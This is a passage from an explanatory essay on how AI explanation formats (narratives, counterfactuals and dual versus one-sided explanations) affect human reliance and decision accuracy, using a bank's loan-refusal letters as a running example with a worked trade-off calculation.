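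The XAIstories experiments by Martens and colleagues come closer to measuring decisions. Readers of the SHAP stories understood the model's reasoning better than readers of the plots, but Marusich and colleagues point out that the stories did not affect whether people's own decisions agreed with the model's. This suggests that a narrative can improve comprehension without increasing reliance, at least for subjective decisions. Because such decisions have no correct answer, the experiments can't show whether the stories would help anyone catch a mistake.

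Attributions sometimes improve decisions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* cites experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps over images helped domain experts find manufacturing defects and read medical images. An expert can compare the highlighted area with what they know a defect looks like, but a case worker who reads that a new job added 0.15 to a risk score has no similar way to check that number. In an earlier experiment by members of Marusich's team, adding explanations to a classifier's predictions did not make people more accurate.

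The energy experiments, in which narratives misled language-model judges about unusual inputs, are no substitute for a test of people's decisions.

For counterfactual flips, the available result again measures preference. In the XAIstories research, about 90% of general users found a story based on counterfactuals more convincing than the counterfactuals alone. But a convincing story about a flip can lead an applicant to make the wrong change. The natural test is to give people a refusal letter, ask what they would change before applying again, and run the model on the changed application. The share approved would show whether the tested flips in a revised letter help.

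This measure suits applicants better than acceptance rates do, because applicants can't overturn a refusal and may gain little from accepting that it was right. Case workers need to know which refusals to overturn, so a list of changes that would flip the decision may matter less to them than evidence that the model is unreliable for this applicant. A bank should therefore test the same letter separately with applicants and case workers.

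### What caution costs

Information that makes readers more careful can also slow them down. In the experiment with Theta, people spent an average of 0.89 minutes on a question when they saw a wrong answer alone, and 1.39 minutes when it came with sources. Those who opened a source took 2.11 minutes, about twice as long as those who ignored the links. On the medical questions, however, uncertainty displays did not significantly change how long people took.

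Length alone also takes up readers' time. The dual explanations could run to 500 words, twice the limit for the one-sided ones. In the experiment with students and incomes, the most persuasive explanations slowed people's decisions, even though the measured times left out much of the reading because timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen.

Readers may also like balanced explanations less. Participants rated 72.4% of the dual explanations helpful, compared with 83.0% of the one-sided ones, a statistically significant difference. A company that chooses between prompts by customer satisfaction would probably pick the one-sided version, even though it led people to accept more wrong answers.

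The cost that matters most is probably the rejection of right outputs. Compared with one-sided explanations, dual explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points and of right answers by 6.3. The second difference was not significant, but it could outweigh the first if the model is usually right. Suppose that people's acceptance rates stay the same and that 90% of the model's answers are right. Then

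$$\begin{aligned}
\text{dual} &= 0.9 \times 0.677 + 0.1 \times 0.531 \approx 0.66\\
\text{one-sided} &= 0.9 \times 0.740 + 0.1 \times 0.420 \approx 0.71
\end{aligned}$$

If 90% of the model's answers were right, people would make fewer correct judgments with dual explanations than with the other format, and someone who accepted every answer would be correct 90% of the time. The two formats would lead to equally many correct judgments if about 64% of the answers were right. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because people would probably accept more answers from a model they knew to be accurate.

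Some mistakes may also do more harm than others. At 90% accuracy, the dual explanations would still be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did at least five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may easily do that much harm. In the bank's case, wrongly confirming a refusal deprives an applicant of a loan, and wrongly overturning one leads to a default. The bank and the applicant will weigh these harms differently.

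Case workers would have less reason to overturn correct refusals if the software added doubts to the letter only when the retrained versions of the model disagreed.

Another option is to change what people do before they read the explanation. Palod and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that cognitive forcing functions can reduce overreliance. These make people think about a problem themselves instead of accepting the model's suggestion. For example, the bank could have case workers record their own decision on an application before they see the model's score. This would add time to every application, including the many that need no correction.

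Less overreliance is not always a net gain, however. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several ways of making people rely less on a language model's advice about logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Palod and colleagues summarise the study as finding that these methods reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. Marusich and colleagues summarise it more favourably, saying that a permanent disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance, while other interventions reduced overreliance but slowed people down. A bank that tries any of these methods should count the correct refusals that case workers overturn as carefully as the incorrect refusals they confirm.
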